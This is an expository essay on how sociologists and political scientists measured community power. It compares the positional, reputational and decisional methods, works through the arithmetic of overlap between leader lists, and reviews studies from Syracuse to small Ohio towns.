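# Measuring Community Power with Several Methods and Across Many Cities

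## Three ways to find out who holds power in a city

Community power research is the study of who makes the decisions that shape a town or city, and how many people share in making them. American sociologists and political scientists developed the field in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly by studying one city at a time. Two books framed their debate. In *Community Power Structure* (1953), Floyd Hunter argued that a small group of leaders, drawn heavily from business, held power in Atlanta, Georgia. The political scientist Robert Dahl studied New Haven, Connecticut, and concluded in *Who Governs?* (1961) that different people led on different issues and that no elite ruled the city any longer.

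Hunter asked well-placed residents of Atlanta whom they considered powerful, while Dahl reconstructed particular decisions in New Haven and recorded who got their way. Because both the cities and the methods were different, nobody could tell whether power was really distributed differently in the two cities or whether the two methods would have given opposite pictures of the same place. The answer mattered for judging how democratic American cities were in practice, since almost every adult could vote but wealth, knowledge and access to officials were very unequal.

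### What the researchers meant by power

Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) starts from the everyday idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not do otherwise. Dahl measures the amount of A's power as a difference between two probabilities, M = p1 − p2, where p1 is the probability that B responds in a certain way when A makes some move, and p2 is the probability that B responds that way when A does not. Suppose the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the president appeals for an increase on national television, and a 0.1 chance if he stays silent. Then M is 0.3. If the two chances are equal, M is zero, and the appeal gives the president no power over that vote.

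Each value of M applies to one kind of move and one kind of response. Dahl called the range of responses that A can affect the scope of A's power, and he saw no satisfying way to add up power across scopes. He could make ten students sit an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl thought it would be arbitrary to say which of them had more power. Yet anyone who draws up a single list of a city's forty most powerful people has to make comparisons of this kind.

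Dahl's definition is also difficult to apply in practice, because a researcher can see what B did after A acted but not what B would have done if A had not acted. Dahl accepted that working measures would fall short of his definition and would probably differ from one another in important ways. The three methods below are such measures.

Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, as did most community studies. In *Community Power Structure: A Methodological Analysis and Comparison* (1971), a study of two small towns in Ohio, Given and Mitchell chose "influence" as the general term, by which they meant the capacity to change the course of events through an office, a reputation or personal ties.

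### The positional method: who holds the top offices?

The positional method identifies the powerful by the formal offices they hold in government, business and associations. According to Hoffmann-Lange's *Methods of Elite Identification* (2018), the researcher first decides roughly how many people the budget will cover, then chooses the sectors of society to include, picks the most important organizations in each sector, and finds the top posts and the people in them. Because some people hold several posts, the list of names is shorter than the list of offices. A German national study of 1995 began with 4,587 positions and ended with 3,941 individuals.

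This is the most practical of the three methods because its data are mostly public documents. It is also reliable, meaning that two researchers who follow the same written rules should produce nearly the same list. It can also be used to study periods from which nobody is left to interview.

The best-known weakness of the positional method is that it doesn't show whether people use the power their offices give them. Dahl calls an office a base of power, a resource that its holder may exploit or leave idle. The method also misses people who have no title but know everyone, and it has no rule for how many positions to include. C. Wright Mills, in his national study *The Power Elite* (1956), took the top two or three posts in each of the hundred or so largest corporations. Scott (2012), in *Studying Power*, regards such boundaries as unavoidably arbitrary and asks only that researchers state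 them clearly and apply them consistently. Hoffmann-Lange points out that a positional list gives every officeholder the same weight, so it can make power look more dispersed than it is.

### The reputational method: whom do informed people regard as influential?

The reputational method identifies leaders by asking informants instead of consulting a directory. Rice (1982), in *Who Rules in Local Communities*, distinguishes a one-step version, in which informants name the community's leaders, from a two-step version, in which a panel of judges chooses from a list supplied by other informants. Hunter used the two-step version in Atlanta, gathering names from civic organizations, newspaper editors and other civic leaders in four arenas: business, government, civic affairs, and "society" and wealth. Judges then picked a top ten for each arena, and the forty people with the most votes became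 his community influentials.

Informants may know about people who work behind the scenes and appear in no minutes, but their answers only show who they believe has power. Scott says the method at best reveals images of power, and he cites the absence of African Americans from Hunter's list in Atlanta. Black residents of the city did have little power in the early 1950s, but Hunter suspected that his informants were also unable or unwilling to recognize those who had some, so he ran a separate study of the Black community.

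Rice collects other objections from critics. Raymond Wolfinger complained that a question about power in general ignores scope, because a banker whom everyone names may have no influence in school politics. Nelson Polsby asked how many "top leaders" a city is supposed to have, and what separates them from the rest. This matters in practice because the researcher sets the cut-off. Given and Mitchell interviewed 18 people in a town they called Riverview and counted as a community influential anyone who received at least four mentions. Six people qualified. The elite would have had five members with a threshold of five mentions, and three with a threshold of nine.

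The reputational method also had defenders. William Gamson, who studied 54 New England communities, argued that a reputation for influence is itself a resource because it helps its owner persuade others. On this view, a reputational study measures something real even when a person's reputation doesn't match their behaviour. That seems right, though it is a more modest claim than saying the study identifies the people who run the town.

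### The decisional method: who took part, and who prevailed?

In the decisional method, the researcher selects some important decisions, reconstructs each from documents, newspapers, interviews and sometimes direct observation, and records who took part and who prevailed. Dahl chose three issue-areas in New Haven: urban redevelopment, the public schools and nominations for political office. He credited people with direct influence when they successfully initiated or vetoed a proposal.

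Dahl identified 50 top leaders this way. According to Hoffmann-Lange's summary, 27 had succeeded on a single decision, 20 on more than one decision within one area, and only 3 in more than one area. Eleven of the 50 came from the city's social and economic notables. Dahl took the figures as evidence that influence was specialized and dispersed. They do support him, but the 27 people with one success could not have appeared in two areas whatever the structure of power was, so the relevant proportion is 3 of the remaining 23.

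Of the three methods, this one comes closest to Dahl's definition because it examines what people did and what followed. Each decision takes a great deal of work to study, so researchers can cover only a few, and their results depend heavily on which issues and years they choose. Scott worries that without some prior account of who gains and loses in a city, a researcher may end up studying marginal decisions that the real rulers could safely leave to others. The method can also credit the wrong person. A deputy may be acting for someone who is absent, and an official may drop a plan because he expects a powerful person to object. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made a related complaint, that the method misses demands that never reach the agenda.

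In practice the methods overlap. Dahl and Hunter differed in their later steps, but Scott points out that Dahl began with a list of officeholders and notables, much as Hunter began with the leaders of organizations.

### Several methods in one city, or one method in many cities

By the early 1960s the argument had become hard to settle with more single-city studies, because each new study examined a different city, usually with the researcher's favourite method. John Walton's later review of the literature suggested that the choice of method helped to predict the result. Penn State Extension's *Identifying Local Power Structures to Facilitate Community Development* (2023), a guide for people who organize local projects, still warns that the technique will probably affect the type of leader it identifies.

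Some researchers responded with triangulation, which means measuring power in the same city by several methods and comparing the results. If one method identifies bankers as powerful and another identifies school officials, differences between cities cannot explain the disagreement. Domhoff's *Basics of Studying Power* argues more generally that power is an underlying trait that researchers can know only through imperfect signs, so they should combine very different types of signs so that the irrelevant part of each cancels out.

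Combining methods cancels out their errors only if those errors are unrelated. Suppose a researcher picks informants because they hold office, and these informants mostly name other officeholders. The reputational list will then agree with the positional list, and both may miss the same people. Disagreement between the lists is also hard to interpret, because there is no independent record of who holds power to check them against. Even if all three methods agreed about one city, that wouldn't show whether other cities resemble it.

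Other researchers used one standard instrument in many cities. Because the method stayed constant, they could compare differences in the results with differences in population, industry or form of government. Terry Clark wanted researchers to ask where, when and with what effects particular people govern, as well as who they are, which requires studying more than one city. Given and Mitchell made the smallest possible comparison, using the same steps to choose judges and respondents in each of their two towns. In the literature, they had found only one earlier comparison of two communities within one geographically similar area, although another scholar had by then counted more than 559 studies of community power.

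An instrument used in every city can be wrong in all of them. If it overstates the role of business by the same amount in each, the ranking of cities is still correct, but no single city's score can be trusted. If the error varies from city to city, the ranking is unreliable too. For example, informants in a town of 8,000 people may know all the main actors personally, while those in a city of a million know only their own part of it. These differences in knowledge could then appear in a reputational survey as differences in power. Dealing with both problems would require using several methods in each of many cities, which would multiply the cost.

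### The arithmetic of overlap

Comparing methods usually means comparing lists of names. Overlap is the share of names that two lists have in common, and it depends on whether the total is the names on one list or on both lists combined. Suppose two methods each pick 40 leaders from the same pool of 400 plausible candidates, and 16 people appear on both lists. Together the lists contain 40 + 40 − 16 = 64 different names.

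| What the figure describes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared names as a share of either list | 16 ÷ 40 | 40% |
| Shared names as a share of all names listed | 16 ÷ 64 | 25% |
| Candidates whom both methods classify alike, as leader or non-leader | (16 + 336) ÷ 400 | 88% |
| Shared names expected by chance | 40 × 40 ÷ 400 | 4 names |

All three percentages describe the same two lists. The 88 percent figure is the least informative, because most of it comes from the 336 people neither method picked.

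The chance figure is the number of names two lists would share if the methods were unrelated. The first list includes one candidate in ten, so a second list of 40 names drawn at random should contain about four of the people on the first. The actual overlap of 16 is four times that number, and random draws would almost never produce it. The two methods are clearly measuring something in common, even though each lists 24 people whom the other leaves out.

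The overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the pool. With 100 candidates instead of 400, two random lists of 40 would share 16 names on average, so the same result would be no better than chance. If the pool included all 100,000 adults in a city, the expected overlap would fall to 0.016 names, and even two shared names would look impressive. Limiting the pool to people with some plausible claim to leadership makes the test more demanding, but researchers have to decide who belongs in it.

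Overlap between lists is even harder to interpret when the lists differ in length. Hicks, Traag and Reinanda (2015), in *Old Questions, New Techniques*, compared a positional list of 1,178 Indonesian officeholders with a list of 815 people identified, partly by computer, from names that often appeared together in newspaper articles. The lists shared 263 names. Hicks and colleagues reported this as 22 percent of the positional list, but it is also 32 percent of the newspaper list and 15 percent of all names on either. The first figure could not have exceeded 69 percent, because the newspaper list has only 815 names. The total also hides a large difference between cabinet members and legislators. The newspaper list included every cabinet member on the positional list but only 14 percent of the legislators.

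Hicks and colleagues compare their 22 percent with results from a study of an Indian community, where 55 percent of a positional list reappeared on a decisional list and 49 percent on a reputational one. These percentages are all shares of a positional list, but they cannot be ranked as they stand because a longer second list has room for more of the positional names and will match more of them by chance. The 55 percent might therefore reflect closer agreement between the methods or just a looser cut-off for the second list. Readers need the length of both lists, the number of shared names and the size of the pool to tell which.

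## Syracuse: four measures of leadership in one city

An early attempt at triangulation took place in Syracuse, in upstate New York. Linton Freeman, a mathematical sociologist, taught at Syracuse University from 1956 to 1967, according to the University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam*. In *Locating leaders in local communities* (1963), Freeman, Fararo and Bloomberg, working with Morris Sunshine, compared four ways of finding the city's leaders: participation in community decisions, activity in voluntary associations, reputation and formal position.

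This section omits the article's number of issues, agreement rates, types of leader, and comparison of people with organizations because no copy was available to check them. The project also led to two books, Freeman's *Patterns of local community leadership* (1968) and *Metropolitan decision-making*, by Freeman and others. The 1968 book was a main source for *Identification of Minority Community Leadership for Involvement in Transportation Project Planning* (Guseman and Hall, 1977), a manual for Texas highway officials. The manual shows what the measures assume and how a researcher can apply them, although the Syracuse team's own rules may have differed.

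### What each measure assumes

Guseman and Hall use Freeman's definition of leadership as an activity of the few that affects many. This is looser than Dahl's definition of power, which requires getting someone to do what they would not otherwise have done. Freeman's definition also leaves open what kind of activity counts, and each measure rests on a different assumption about that.

Researchers who identify leaders by formal position assume that power comes mainly from the authority vested in that position, while those who identify them by reputation assume that leadership is too complex to observe directly. The decisional method, as the manual describes it, treats active participation as leadership.

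Activity in associations is harder to classify. The manual treats it as part of the positional method. A researcher adds up each person's memberships and offices in local organizations, then selects those who are above average in both. Suppose the average person on the list belongs to three organizations and holds 1.5 offices. A bank president whose only organization is the bank would fall below both averages, while someone who belonged to five small clubs and was treasurer of two would exceed both. A list of the city's top posts would probably include the banker and leave out the treasurer. Syracuse had separate measures for position and for activity in associations, so a researcher can see whether they select different people.

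### From decisions to a ranked list

A decisional study begins with the choice of issues. Guseman and Hall recommend using informants, public meetings and local newspapers to find decisions that matter to the locality and have broad objectives. Nelson Polsby's criteria, which Rice lists, concern a decision's outcome: how it affects people, how many kinds of community resources it distributes and in what amounts, and how drastically it changes the existing distribution. A researcher can apply these criteria properly only after working out what the decision did, which is much of the work of studying it.

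Neither set of criteria specifies how many issues to study or how far back to go. Michael Aiken and Paul Mott, whom Rice quotes, also asked how to sample issues and when an issue becomes a decision. Sampling is especially hard because no city keeps a complete list of its decisions. A researcher who works from newspapers will find the controversies they covered but may miss a routine contract renewal that involved more money.

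After choosing the issues, the researcher groups them into fields such as education or housing and identifies the main actors in each. The researcher then interviews those actors to get more names, and continues until nobody mentions anyone new. But participants are likely to remember the people they dealt with, so the search could miss a separate group working on the same decision.

The manual then divides each programme of action into five phases: initiation, organizing sponsors, setting goals, recruiting support and carrying out the plan. It measures people's influence within a programme by how many phases they took part in, and their scope by how many fields they were active in.

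These two counts can rank the same people in opposite orders. For example, a woman might work on all five phases of a school building programme and on nothing else, while a man might help set the goals of four programmes in different fields but take no further part in them. She scores higher on influence (five phases to one), and he scores higher on scope (four fields to one). She has five acts in total and he has four. A study has to choose one of these rankings, or a rule for combining them, before it can compare participants with a reputational list.

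The reputational list depends on a similar choice. Researchers following the manual rank people by the number of nominations they receive, then set the cut-off at the average for those with at least two. Suppose eight people receive 12, 9, 5, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 nominations. The average for the six people with two or more is 5.5, so two of them count as key leaders. Including the people with a single nomination would lower the average to about 4.4 and add a third key leader.

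### Is taking part the same as having influence?

Rice says the main assumption of the decisional approach is that participation in decisions leads to leadership, and he includes Freeman, and Bloomberg and Sunshine, among the researchers who used it. Dahl used a stricter test in New Haven, where he gave credit for successfully initiating or vetoing a proposal. Counting participation gives the same credit to people who argued for a proposal and lost, and perhaps to people who attended the meeting and said nothing.

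The difference matters because people often take part when they have something to lose. Guseman and Hall interviewed 70 residents and 20 activists in East Side, their name for a Black neighbourhood in a large Texas city where the state planned to widen a freeway. They distinguished three groups: residents who were not harmed by the project and took little interest; residents who were personally affected, perhaps because their homes stood in its path; and influential people who were not personally affected but worried about the damage to the area. They thought that methods for identifying leaders would generally pick out the third group.

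Counting who turned up does not necessarily measure influence. A family about to lose its home has good reason to attend every hearing, and could rank above a minister who made one telephone call to the highway department. The family's attendance would show how much the decision mattered to them, but not that they affected the route. A stronger measure would compare what each participant wanted with what happened, though even that would give too much credit to people who happened to want what officials had already decided to do.

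Participation is still useful evidence, though it is better for questioning a person's reputation for power than for showing that the most frequent participants run the city. If someone took no part in a city's major decisions and sent nobody on their behalf, we need evidence that they had influence in some other way before we call them a leader. A reputational study that shows only that people think they are powerful doesn't provide that evidence.

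### Counting organizations instead of people

A measure of personal participation also misses people who act through subordinates. The head of a utility company may have a reputation for power and hold an important office, but send the company's lawyer to every meeting about a new industrial district. The lawyer then appears on the list of participants, while the head appears on the lists based on reputation and office. One remedy is to replace each name with the person's organization and compare the lists again.

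An invented example shows how much this can change. Suppose a reputational list contains the heads of ten organizations, and a participation list contains ten people from ten different organizations. Two people are on both lists. Five other participants work for organizations whose heads are on the reputational list, and the remaining three have no connection to it.

| Unit counted | Matches | Share of either list | Pool of candidates | Matches expected by chance |
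|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 20% | 200 | 0.5 |
| Organizations | 7 | 70% | 40 | 2.5 |

Agreement rises from 20 to 70 percent without any new information about who influenced a decision. Part of the increase is due to chance, because a city has fewer organizations than potential leaders, so two lists of organizations will share more entries at random. In the example, chance accounts for two of the five additional matches on average. Seven matches is still far more than random lists would usually produce, so the organizations that people regard as powerful do send more participants than others.

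That could be because the heads give instructions and their staff carry them out, or because large organizations have specialists who know the subject and largely make their own decisions. The two explanations differ on who holds power, and a table of organizations can't show which is right. A researcher would need to find cases in which the head and the subordinate wanted different things, and see whose preference the organization pursued.

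### What one city can establish

Guseman and Hall conclude from the literature that the three main methods usually don't produce identical lists but normally agree substantially about the top leaders. A single agreement rate can obscure this pattern. Two methods might both place the mayor and the largest employer near the top but disagree about the next thirty names, where small differences in nominations or attendance decide who is included. Comparing the top five, top ten and top forty separately would show whether this was happening.

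A study of one city can still disprove the claim that the methods always identify the same people, because one clear exception is enough.

The choice of issues also limits the conclusion. The decisional evidence in East Side came from a single freeway dispute, so it could not show whether different people led in different fields or the same few led on everything. Guseman and Hall did ask residents about influential people in general, and found few generalized leaders. They attributed this to the neighbourhood's close ties with decision-making in the wider city.

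Studying many issues, as a citywide project can, deals with that problem and makes the result less dependent on one unusual controversy. It does not answer Bachrach and Baratz's complaint that some demands never become issues. Raymond Wolfinger replied, in Rice's summary, that researchers have to study events and cannot determine who rules from events that did not happen. Wolfinger was right that a non-event leaves less evidence, but that is a reason to limit a study's conclusions to the decisions it examined, however many there were, and not extend them to matters that no one managed to raise.

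## Other towns where the methods were compared

Other researchers compared the methods in towns much smaller than Syracuse, where one team could hope to interview nearly everyone with a claim to leadership. If the methods produce different results mainly because nobody can know a whole city, the results should differ less in these towns.

### Two New York towns, studied once

In *Men at the top*, Presthus (1964) compared two small towns in New York State that he called Edgewood and Riverview. This was the earlier two-town comparison that Given and Mitchell had found. By their summary, a small coalition controlled many areas of town life.

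Presthus thought the dispute between the two schools was partly about words. He wrote, in a passage Rice quotes, that sociologists found monopoly and called it elitism, while political scientists found oligopoly and gave it the more honorific name of pluralism. If he was right, two researchers could list the same leaders and still describe the town in opposite ways.

L. Vaughn Blankenship, also writing in 1964, compared reputation with participation in decisions in two small New York communities. He found "considerable overlap" between the two measures and described leadership in the towns as "reputation and action joined". He recommended using the two methods together because each school could explain away the other's results. Pluralists could say that Hunter's followers assumed a power structure, asked questions that limited how many people informants could name, and talked mostly to businessmen.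 Hunter's followers could reply that anyone who studies processes instead of structures will find no structure.

Rice concludes from this that researchers who use two or more methods get similar results. Two towns are weak evidence for such a general claim, especially as he gives neither the lengths of the lists nor the number of shared names. With two lists of 20, one reader might call 8 shared names considerable while another might require 16.

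Blankenship also wrote a chapter of Presthus's book. Both men published in 1964 on two small communities in the same state, so they almost certainly drew on the same fieldwork. I treat their studies as a single case to avoid counting the same towns twice.

### Reputation and office in four towns

*An Integrative Analysis of Voluntary Associational Leadership and Reputational Influence* (1965) compared people reputed to be influential with the formal leaders of voluntary associations in four towns. Its results table gives the length of each list, the actual overlap and the largest possible overlap, which is the length of the shorter list. If a town had 12 reputed influentials and 60 association officers, and 9 people were on both lists, the overlap would be 75 percent of the maximum but only 15 percent of the officers, so most officers would not be reputed influentials.

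The study's main conclusion was that nobody can assume in advance how much leading an association adds to a person's general influence. Associations are central to public life in some towns and matter much less in others. Counting memberships and offices, as Guseman and Hall's manual does, could therefore measure influence well in one town and badly in another.

The study also recommended combining the positional and reputational methods, though almost any result would have supported that advice. High overlap between the two lists would suggest that they confirm each other, and low overlap would suggest that either method alone misses people the other would identify.

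### Reputation put to the test in Ohio

In southern Ohio, Given and Mitchell asked whether people with a reputation for influence actually exerted it. The two towns they studied, Riverview and Newtown, each had fewer than 10,000 people. This Riverview is a different town from the one Presthus studied under the same pseudonym.

In each town the researchers began with the county agricultural agent, who suggested people who knew about politics, schools, religion, farming or business. From these people they chose nine judges in Riverview and eight in Newtown. The judges named people who could make things happen in the town or keep them from happening. The researchers then tried to interview everyone the judges had named at least twice, and reached 18 people in Riverview and 26 of 34 in Newtown. They used these interviewees' mentions to decide who counted as a reputed community influential.

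The four-mention threshold applied in both towns, but it was stricter in Riverview, where four mentions meant 22 percent of the interviewees, than in Newtown, where they meant only 15 percent. An equal percentage would have required six mentions in Newtown and excluded three of the six people whom Given and Mitchell analysed there.

They then looked for signs of influence in four spheres of town life: business, civic organizations, schools and local government. In Riverview they found enough evidence to accept the hypothesis that reputed influentials exerted influence in all four. Three of the six held important posts in the town's banks, and four were trustees of the hospital, the largest private employer. One was president of the school board, and 13 of the 18 interviewees named him as influential in education, while 4 named the city superintendent. Two others, both lawyers, chaired the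 local Republican and Democratic parties and had mobilized both parties behind a referendum to change the structure of local government. The town now had a city manager, who said that officials talked to "the top leaders" before deciding anything important.

The case was weakest for civic organizations. Five of the six influentials belonged to the Chamber of Commerce, but two of those five had attended no meetings in the past year. Ten of the 18 interviewees called the Chamber influential, while five of the six influentials said that no organization in town had influence. The sixth man, a bank president, belonged to no civic organization. He said that when something important came up, he invited the key people to dinner at his cabin in the country.

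The evidence from Riverview is less independent than it looks. The posts in banks and at the hospital show what the six could have done. The 13 mentions in education also measure reputation, but on a narrower subject. Only the referendum is a decision in which influentials got what they wanted, and the account of it came from one of the two lawyers.

Given and Mitchell rejected the hypothesis in Newtown. The reputed influentials there included the mayor and two city council members, whereas none of the six in Riverview held city office. A researcher who checked reputation only against city office would have concluded that the reputational method worked better in Newtown.

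Two informal committees had recently worked on projects in the town. One visited brick company workers at home to head off a strike, and the other obtained federal approval for a technical training centre. The committees had at least six members between them, but only one, a bank president, was a reputed influential. Two random lists of six drawn from the 34 people the judges had nominated would also share about one name (6 × 6 ÷ 34 = 1.06). The reputational list therefore did no better than chance at identifying the committ​ee members, although lists this short are weak evidence.

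The bank president had only six mentions. The two people with the most, 15 and 11, no longer seemed to be active in the town's decisions. A cut-off of seven would have kept both and removed the one person who was on the committees. Given and Mitchell concluded that reputation lags behind activity because new leaders need time to become known and old ones stay known after they withdraw.

They also blamed outside control. One man who had moved away owned a controlling interest in the local bank and was president of a plant with more than 100 workers. Another employer was an absentee-owned corporation, which ran its local plant from headquarters elsewhere. Local merchants raised $30,000 to help it improve and enlarge its premises, since it could otherwise have left town. The interviewees knew the company mattered, but none of its managers appeared on the list.

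The rejection in Newtown is somewhat uncertain because Given and Mitchell left two of the eight people who reached the threshold out of the main analysis. One was a millionaire who lived in a smaller community nearby. The other, who was ill, was president of a savings and loan company. He employed his son-in-law, who headed the town's development council and was active in the Junior Chamber of Commerce, the organization that most interviewees named as influential. One judge said that the "young blood moved ahead with the approval and money of the old blood". If that was true, the older man, who was on the reputational list, may have had a good deal to do with the new projects.

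Conway (1973), in *Economic Dominants and Community Power*, reported a more favourable result from a later pair of communities. He studied power there in 1969–70 using the reputational and decisional methods, and compared his results with earlier reputational studies of the same places. He concluded that his results verified the earlier ones and supported combining the two methods. Given the Newtown findings, his decisional evidence is more valuable than his reputational evidence, because a repeated reputational survey might only show that reputations last.

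### Lawrence: who wanted what, and who got it?

Given and Mitchell had to infer influence from posts, anecdotes and a handful of projects. Schumaker (1991), in *Critical Pluralism, Democratic Performance, and Community Power*, used a more systematic test in Lawrence, Kansas. He used interviews and surveys to find out what different kinds of people wanted on 29 issues, then compared those preferences with what happened. The issues included six on economic development, seven on public services and welfare, and five on the future of the downtown.

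This test distinguishes taking part from prevailing, which a count of participants does not. It can also identify people who got the outcome they wanted without taking part.

Suppose, for example, that business leaders favour 14 proposals and oppose another 14, and the city adopts 10 of those they favour and 4 of those they oppose. The difference between the two adoption rates, a measure similar to Dahl's measure of power, is 10/14 − 4/14, or about 0.43. But if elected officials wanted exactly the same things, they would also score 0.43, and the scores wouldn't show who had influenced whom. Only issues on which the two groups disagreed can help show that, and there may be very few. Schumaker reports some of his comparisons, such as those between social classes, both with and without statistical controls, which helps when groups' preferences overlap.

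His choice of issues also partly answers Bachrach and Baratz's complaint about demands that never reach the agenda, because he included routine matters and "nonissues" as well as controversies. But a researcher has to notice a nonissue to include it, so this design could still miss the most thoroughly suppressed demands.

Schumaker concluded that elected representatives and citizens had more influence, direct or indirect, than economic elites, bureaucrats, group leaders or individual activists. He also found that when advantaged and disadvantaged parts of the community disagreed, the advantaged usually won. He thought these inequalities had arguably legitimate explanations, but some readers thought this view too favorable to the existing arrangements.

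The two findings are compatible, because officials may decide most issues without taking orders from business leaders and still decide them mostly as better-off residents prefer. A list of leaders would show the officials' role but not who tends to benefit. Schumaker also ranked the city's notables by reputation for 1983–1985, but ranking high in reputation is a different kind of success from often getting favourable outcomes.

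### How much did the methods agree?

Given and Mitchell calculated no overlap percentages, so the Ohio figures below come from counting the people in their account.

| Place | Population | What the researchers compared | List lengths | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two New York towns (Presthus; Blankenship) | Small | Reputation and participation in decisions | None in Rice's summary | "Considerable" |
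| Four towns (*An Integrative Analysis*) | Varied | Reputation and office in associations | None in the abstract | None in the abstract |
| Riverview, Ohio | Under 10,000 | Reputation and city office | 6 reputed influentials | 0 names |
| Newtown, Ohio | Under 10,000 | Reputation and city office | 6 reputed influentials; mayor and 6 council members | 3 names, 50% of the reputed influentials |
| Newtown, Ohio | Under 10,000 | Reputation and work on two projects | 6 reputed influentials; at least 6 committee members | 1 name, 17% of the reputed influentials |
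| Two communities (Conway) | None in the abstract | Reputation and decisions | None in the abstract | None in the abstract |
| Lawrence, Kansas | About 50,000 | Preferences and outcomes on 29 issues | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The three Ohio agreement rates range from zero to 50 percent, although the same researchers produced every reputational list by the same steps. Most of that variation comes from differences in what they compared the lists with, so an average agreement rate for the reputational method would mean very little.

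### Is agreement higher in small towns?

Given and Mitchell thought that in a closed town like Riverview, people soon work out who is exerting influence, even behind the scenes. Informants in a larger place have more people to keep track of. The four-town study found that the larger the town, the more people it took to account for any given share of the nominations. *Community structure and leadership structure*, a comparison of 39 communities, also found that leadership was more decentralized in places with larger populations, but it concluded that population and similar statistics were poor predictors of how leadership was organized.

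Even so, a small town could have a higher percentage of overlap just because it has fewer plausible leaders, which makes chance matches more likely. Suppose two methods each list 20 leaders in a town with 50 plausible candidates and in a city with 400. Random lists would share 8 names on average in the town and 1 in the city. If the real lists share 10 names in the town and 8 in the city, the overlap is higher in the town, at 50 percent against 40. But the methods agree more in the city relative to chance, since they share 7 more names there than random lists would, compared with 2 more in the town.

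The Ohio towns are also evidence against size as the main explanation for how well the reputational method works. Both had fewer than 10,000 people, but Given and Mitchell judged that the method worked very well in one and less well in the other. They attributed the difference to outside owners and newly emerging leaders. A small town can have both, and outside owners may have an especially large effect on a town that depends on one or two employers.

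These studies cover too few towns to show whether a town's size affects how well the methods agree. Only the 1965 study made the same comparison in more than two towns. If size had no effect, the overlaps in four towns would still fall in exact order from smallest town to largest one time in 24. Allowing one pair of neighbours in the ranking to be out of order raises that to one in six. Adding the New York and Ohio towns doesn't help much, because Blankenship compared reputation with participation, while the 1965 study compared reputation with office in associations. Any difference between those groups of towns could come from the measures as easily as from the towns.

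## Does low agreement mean error or several kinds of power?

In Newtown, only one of the six people with a reputation for influence sat on the committees behind the town's two recent projects. Given and Mitchell took this as evidence against the reputational method. But the six may have had a kind of power that committee work doesn't reveal, or the lists may have been too short and too dependent on the cut-off to show anything. Researchers have used all three explanations for low agreement between methods, and the remedy depends on which is correct. If a method is faulty, researchers should drop it. If two methods measure different kinds of power, they should keep both and report the results separately. If the problem is how the lists were drawn up, they can redo them by common rules.

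### Is reputation the faulty measure?

According to Rice, Polsby asked how Hunter knew that his judges agreed on what made someone a "top" leader, and that they were right. If one judge goes by wealth and another by success in getting roads built, the sum of their votes has no clear meaning. Polsby also suspected that informants named people connected with whatever issue was prominent at the time. Wolfinger added that a list of leaders doesn't show whether they are allies or enemies, so it can't establish that a ruling group exists. He wrote that the method's findings were "often invalidated and never confirmed".

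Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, cites a case that is hard for the method's defenders to explain. Delbert Miller used the method in Seattle and identified a power structure of big businessmen. The most important issue during his research was a proposed right-to-work law, which would have banned agreements that make union membership a condition of employment. Most of the reputed influentials favoured the law but were afraid to support it publicly, and it failed. Their fear of taking a public position on such an important issue suggests that they did not run the city.

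But that is a single defeat, and states usually decide right-to-work laws. The same businessmen might have strongly influenced Seattle's own budget. Victor Jones and Herbert Kaufman set a stricter test when they objected that Hunter had not shown that Atlanta would have run differently without its elite. Their objection follows from Dahl's definition of power, but it applies equally to the other methods.

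The error may also be in the list that researchers use to check reputations. Rice reports G. William Domhoff's argument that Dahl knew only part of New Haven's notables and of the network behind its urban renewal. If a reputed leader worked through people whom Dahl missed, the low overlap would be evidence of a flaw in the decisional list.

### Does each method find a different kind of power?

Gamson (1966), in *Reputation and resources in community politics*, treated reputation as a resource in its own right, so he thought researchers should judge the reputational method by how well it measures reputation, not by whether reputed leaders take part in decisions. By that standard, low overlap between reputed leaders and participants does not mean the method failed, because people can have a resource and use little of it.

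Gamson's argument can still be tested. If reputation helps people persuade others, the side with more reputed leaders should win more often than an otherwise similar side with fewer. Secondary accounts differ on the size of Gamson's sample. Rice gives 54 New England communities, but 54 may be the number of local issues, from fewer towns. That would be weaker evidence, because issues in the same town involve the same reputed leaders and so are not independent tests.

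Anton (1963), in *Power, Pluralism, and Local Politics*, attributed the different results to different assumptions about what a community is. Reputational researchers, who came mainly from sociology, treated it as a system of action and examined the roles involved in setting its policies. Pluralists, who came mainly from political science, treated it as a collection of individuals and tried to measure how much power each one had. Suppose a bank president retires and his successor takes over all his seats on civic committees. A researcher studying roles would be correct to report no change, and one studying individuals would also be correct to report that one person has lost power and another has gained it.

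Hoffmann-Lange explains the differences by distinguishing the resources people have from whether they take part in decisions. The decisional method includes only active participants, whatever their resources. The reputational method can also identify people who influence decisions indirectly. A retired factory owner whom the mayor telephones before every budget would appear on a reputational list but probably not on the others.

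Resources that seem similar can belong to different people. Wolfinger points out that, by Dahl's criteria, New Haven had 231 social notables and 238 economic notables, but only 24 people were in both groups. People can also have resources without being active in civic affairs. Wolfinger cites Robert and Helen Lynd's study of "Middletown", in which one very wealthy family took no part in them.

These cases make it plausible that methods sometimes disagree because they measure different kinds of power. But researchers could use the same explanation to excuse any failure, by claiming that a method that predicts nothing measures its own kind of power. For each kind of power, they need evidence from something other than the method that first suggested it.

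### Visible, concealed and symbolic leaders

Charles Bonjean, who studied Burlington, North Carolina, treated disagreement among informants as information. After compiling a list of leaders, he asked each person on it to choose and rank the most influential. A researcher can then compare how top leaders and middle-level leaders see each person. *Visible, Symbolic, and Concealed Leaders in a Kentucky County* (Sutton, 1972) used three types of leader that Bonjean had developed. Both groups name a visible leader about equally often. Top leaders name a concealed leader more often than middle-level leaders do, and a symbolic leader less often.

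Sutton asked a random half of the household heads in several rural neighbourhoods to name leaders, then asked the same of people whom the most popular nominees had named at least twice. This produced 26 leaders, but only 14 had at least two nominations from both top and middle-level leaders. Sutton classified those 14 as eight visible, three concealed and three symbolic. Requiring nominations from both groups probably made concealed leaders look rarer than they were, because it would exclude the most concealed leaders, whom top leaders named but no middle-level leader had heard of.

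When there are few informants, apparent types of leader can also arise by chance. Suppose ten top leaders and ten middle-level leaders each have a 50 percent chance of naming a certain man. He is equally well known to both groups, but his totals from the two groups will differ by three or more mentions about a quarter of the time. A researcher could easily mistake him for a concealed or symbolic leader.

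Other researchers repeated Bonjean's procedure with mixed results:

| Place | Result |
|---|---|
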